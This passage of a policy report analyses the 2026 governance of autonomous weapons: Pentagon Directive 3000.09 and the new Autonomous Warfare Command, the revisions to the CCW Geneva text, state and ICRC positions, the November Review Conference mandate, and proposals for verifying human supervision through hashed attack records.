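The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. A commander may exercise this judgment at launch if officials accept that doing so is appropriate for the weapon and its task.

Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. These officials check, among other things, that the weapon has worked in realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, that operators have training and clear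 procedures, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks by missiles and other materiel
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in a similar way
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

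An unsupervised weapon that can kill fits none of these groups, so it must go through the full review. However, the deputy secretary of defense may waive everything except the legal review in cases of urgent military need. Many requests could qualify as urgent in a war, and the waiver would remove the checks on testing and training when the Pentagon was buying weapons fastest.

The directive is also only a policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite without a vote in Congress. The 90-day review was already under way when Tan wrote about it in July 2026, so it should have ended by late October. The Pentagon had apparently published no replacement by early December, so the January 2023 text still seems to apply.

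Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and the act for 2025 requires regular reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 also requires notice of waivers. These provisions help legislators object to a weapon, but they don't block it. The AI Guardrails Act, a bill that Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026, would go further by requiring human authorisation before an autonomous weapon kills. Its effect would depend largely on whether approving an area for the weapon to search counts as authorisation.

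### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. The Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command operating at a basic level by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

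A new combatant command of this kind needs legislation. The planners are to confer with Congress by 31 December about powers for the command to buy equipment and to act in some respects like a separate armed service. According to their memo, if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

The command does not by itself change who must approve an autonomous weapon. Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win the "cost exchange", meaning that the enemy's losses should cost more than American losses. Vincent's account of the mission mentions neither supervision nor testing. Many of the command's drones may have operators, but a headquarters judged on speed and numbers will probably send reviewers more weapons and press them for faster answers, while the Pentagon's independent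 testing office has about half its former staff.

A central command could also improve control by keeping one record of how often each recogniser fails and making every unit use the same rules for a lost link. Whether it does so will depend on the guidance the Pentagon writes over the next year.

### From the December draft to the September report

The December 2025 draft was the basis for the last year of talks in Geneva. In a statement to the meeting on 1 September 2026, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch called the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations "a valuable framework". The group's chair presented a revised text on 3 September, and delegations kept changing details until they adopted the report the following evening.

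| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Prohibits use | Apparently keeps the prohibition |
| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully | States "shall refrain", with narrow exceptions | Chair deleted the paragraph |
| Law that applies | International law, in particular humanitarian law | International law applicable in armed conflict |
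| Role of people | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Limits on an operation | Target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Number of engagements missing from the chair's proposal in the final week |
| Changes to the mission | The weapon cannot change its parameters "significantly" without a person | Apparently kept, with "material" as the test |
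| Legal review | States "should" conduct one | States "must", according to their own obligations |
| Understanding the weapon | People understand its capabilities and limitations | Its use and effects "can be understood" |
| Predictability and reliability | No such requirement | Apparently included, with an explanation of the terms |

The chair explained most of these changes in another United Nations transcript. He deleted the paragraph on manufacture because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The remaining text focuses on how states use these weapons, so a government could build or export one and leave the buyer to decide whether any lawful use exists.

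The new word order in "control and human judgement" makes it easier to count a boundary or a timer as control, with the human judgement exercised beforehand. Israel welcomed the change because the older phrase could suggest that a person must control the weapon continuously. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that compliance may require.

The measures also became less demanding. Bangladesh complained during the final week that expressions such as "can limit" turned safeguards into options. The ICRC noted that two measures required only that users be able to do certain things, and argued that weakening them further would make them meaningless. An army could comply with such a measure by buying a drone that accepts a search boundary, even if it then launched the drone without setting one. Canada, by contrast, did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative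 obligations.

One improvement in the text concerns predictability and reliability. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, found that the December draft lacked language on either. By July, according to the ICRC's working paper, the chair had added requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. On 3 September he acknowledged that some states did not regard the terms in that paragraph as agreed law, but he kept them and clarified their meaning. For an unsupervised weapon, these requirements may be more useful than a general reference to control, because testers can measure reliability.

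None of this creates new law. Just before the adoption, Turkey recorded its understanding that "must" in the text only restates duties a state already has. It added that the references to control and judgement set no new standard and do not require constant control of a weapon, according to another United Nations transcript. Other states may read the same words more strictly, but they agreed to the report knowing Turkey's position.

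### What states and the Red Cross want

In March 2026, the United States proposed different language, "good faith human judgement and care", which met resistance, according to Varella (2026), reporting for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. This standard resembles how military law usually assesses commanders, by what they honestly and reasonably concluded from the information they had. It also avoids suggesting that a missile is unlawful because nobody can steer it after launch.

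However, a commander can act in good faith without having control, which depends partly on the weapon. A commander could honestly trust a recogniser tested only in summer and send it out in snow. "Care" might require the commander to ask about the tests first, but it would not by itself require anyone to have done them. The September text kept "control" but added the phrase "applicable in armed conflict", which is similar to wording the United States had supported.

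Russia sees no need for new restrictions. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate argued that existing law fully applies to autonomous weapons and that they could reduce harm. Russia calls human control important but wants each state to choose its forms and methods. A state could then count a flight programmed the day before as human control, and other states would have no agreed standard for disputing it.

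China's proposal looks tougher. In a 2022 working paper it called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed five basic characteristics:

- enough destructive power to be lethal
- no human intervention or control during the whole task
- no way to terminate the weapon once it has started
- indiscriminate killing, whatever the conditions and targets
- an ability to learn and expand its own functions beyond what people expect

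If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, the ban would cover almost no weapon that an army would want. A Harpy without a link has the first three, but it attacks only radars and does not learn in flight. China described weapons as acceptable if they always remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time. The Harpy does not fit that description either, so the proposal leaves many unsupervised weapons neither banned nor acceptable. At the September meeting, China supported developing rules under the convention and asked for a mandate that every state could accept.

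The ICRC's proposals would have much more effect. In its August paper, the ICRC asked for a ban on weapons that target people and a rule that the rest may target only objects that are military by nature. It cited the difficulty of recognising surrender, and warned that police might adopt weapons made for soldiers and that armed groups and criminals might acquire them.

These two rules would still permit some unsupervised attacks. The launcher-hunting drone could attack a missile launcher with its crew inside, because its target profile represents the launcher, if it also met the law's other requirements. But the second rule would prohibit sending a Molniya to find a propane tank at a gas station, even if the drone flew perfectly.

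### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Geneva group could only make recommendations, and its report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, where the 128 parties had to decide by consensus what to do next. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a legally binding protocol. According to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), a cross-regional group of seven asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027.

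Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule on 23 October, with 15 negotiating days in each of two years and a draft protocol by 2028. That would have given negotiators as many days as the expert group had used in the previous three years. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons. However, large majorities have little effect under a consensus rule, because one country that persists in objecting can block a decision.

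The conference ran past its deadline and ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. It gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that some states had objected to the word "negotiate". According to Jurist, the parties will decide after the drafting, on the group's recommendation, whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

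The United States had favoured voluntary norms, and Russia had raised procedural objections. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel among the countries whose opposition weakened the agreement. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a binding instrument. The campaign Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states as supporting or open to negotiating such an instrument, and it called the mandate watered down.

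The mandate does not promise a treaty, as critics rightly say, but the word "elaborate" does not rule one out. The United Nations used the same verb for the committee that wrote its cybercrime convention. Deciding last whether the text is legally binding may help states agree on details such as time limits, because they do not yet know whether those details will bind them. It may also let opponents of a treaty accept demanding language in 2027 and insist in 2028 that the text remain voluntary.

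Even a binding protocol would apply only to states that chose to join it. Supporters could instead negotiate a separate treaty outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the United States could not veto stricter rules in such a treaty, but they probably would not join it. Until states agree on a protocol or a separate treaty, unsupervised weapons remain subject to existing law and each government's own policies.

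### Checking whether anyone is supervising

A treaty that required supervision would be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles and measure their range, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval may have the same camera, computer, radio and warhead as one that does not. The difference may be a few lines of code, or a setting that a soldier can change in the field.

Suppose an army has 10,000 drones and has secretly removed the approval step from 100 of them. Inspectors who examined the software of 300 drones chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered drone. But if the army made the change a day after the inspection, the inspectors would find none. More inspectors would not solve this, because an army can copy software to a whole fleet in hours.

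Governments also do not want to show their code. In September, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the group's report should require it to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. The reasons for secrecy are military as well as commercial, because an enemy who obtained the code could look for ways to deceive the weapon. Even with full access, inspectors would not know how a commander intended to use a drone, since one that can attack alone might be closely supervised throughout a war.

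Wreckage can sometimes provide evidence of whether a person was controlling a weapon. At Zaporizhzhia, the missing antennas and unencrypted code allowed Ukrainian experts to argue that nobody had been controlling the Molniya. A state that expected such an examination could encrypt the software and install a radio that the drone did not use.

Two physicists, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposed checking the attacks instead of the weapons. Their 2013 paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, assumes a treaty that requires a human decision for each engagement. The armed forces would keep a record of every attack, including what the operator saw, the order to fire and who gave it. To prevent them from inventing the record later, the scheme uses a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer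 calculates from a file. It works as follows:

1. The control station records the attack and calculates the hash of the record.
2. The state sends the hash to an international body but keeps the record secret. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. If another state later alleges that a machine attacked without human control, the body asks for the record of that attack.
4. Inspectors calculate the hash again. If anyone has changed even one frame of the video, the result will almost certainly not match.

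The scheme protects military secrets in most cases, because a state reveals a record only after a credible accusation. It also makes commanders responsible for keeping evidence, which would help courts and the army's own investigators. A state would struggle to explain why it had no record of an attack that left a crater and a drone bearing the state's markings.

But a matching hash proves only that nobody changed the record after the state submitted the hash. A state could falsify the record at the time of the attack, though it would have to do this for every attack that might later come under suspicion. It might also deny that the drone was its own. An operator who approved a target every 20 seconds without looking would still leave a valid record, so inspectors would need to check the times and images as well as the signature.

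No one would approve an unsupervised weapon's individual attacks, so there would be no approval to record. If a treaty allowed such weapons within limits, states could adapt the scheme by submitting a hash of the mission file before launch. That file would contain the target profile, the boundary, the time limit, the software version and the name of the officer who authorised the launch. After a disputed strike, inspectors could compare the file with the place and time of the impact and any software they recovered.

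This would be easier to check than whether somebody had been paying attention. A strike two kilometres outside the boundary, or an hour after the time limit, would be evidence of a breach even if the drone had destroyed itself. An army could still register a generous boundary and a long time limit for every mission, so the treaty would need to set a maximum for each, which the Geneva texts do not do.
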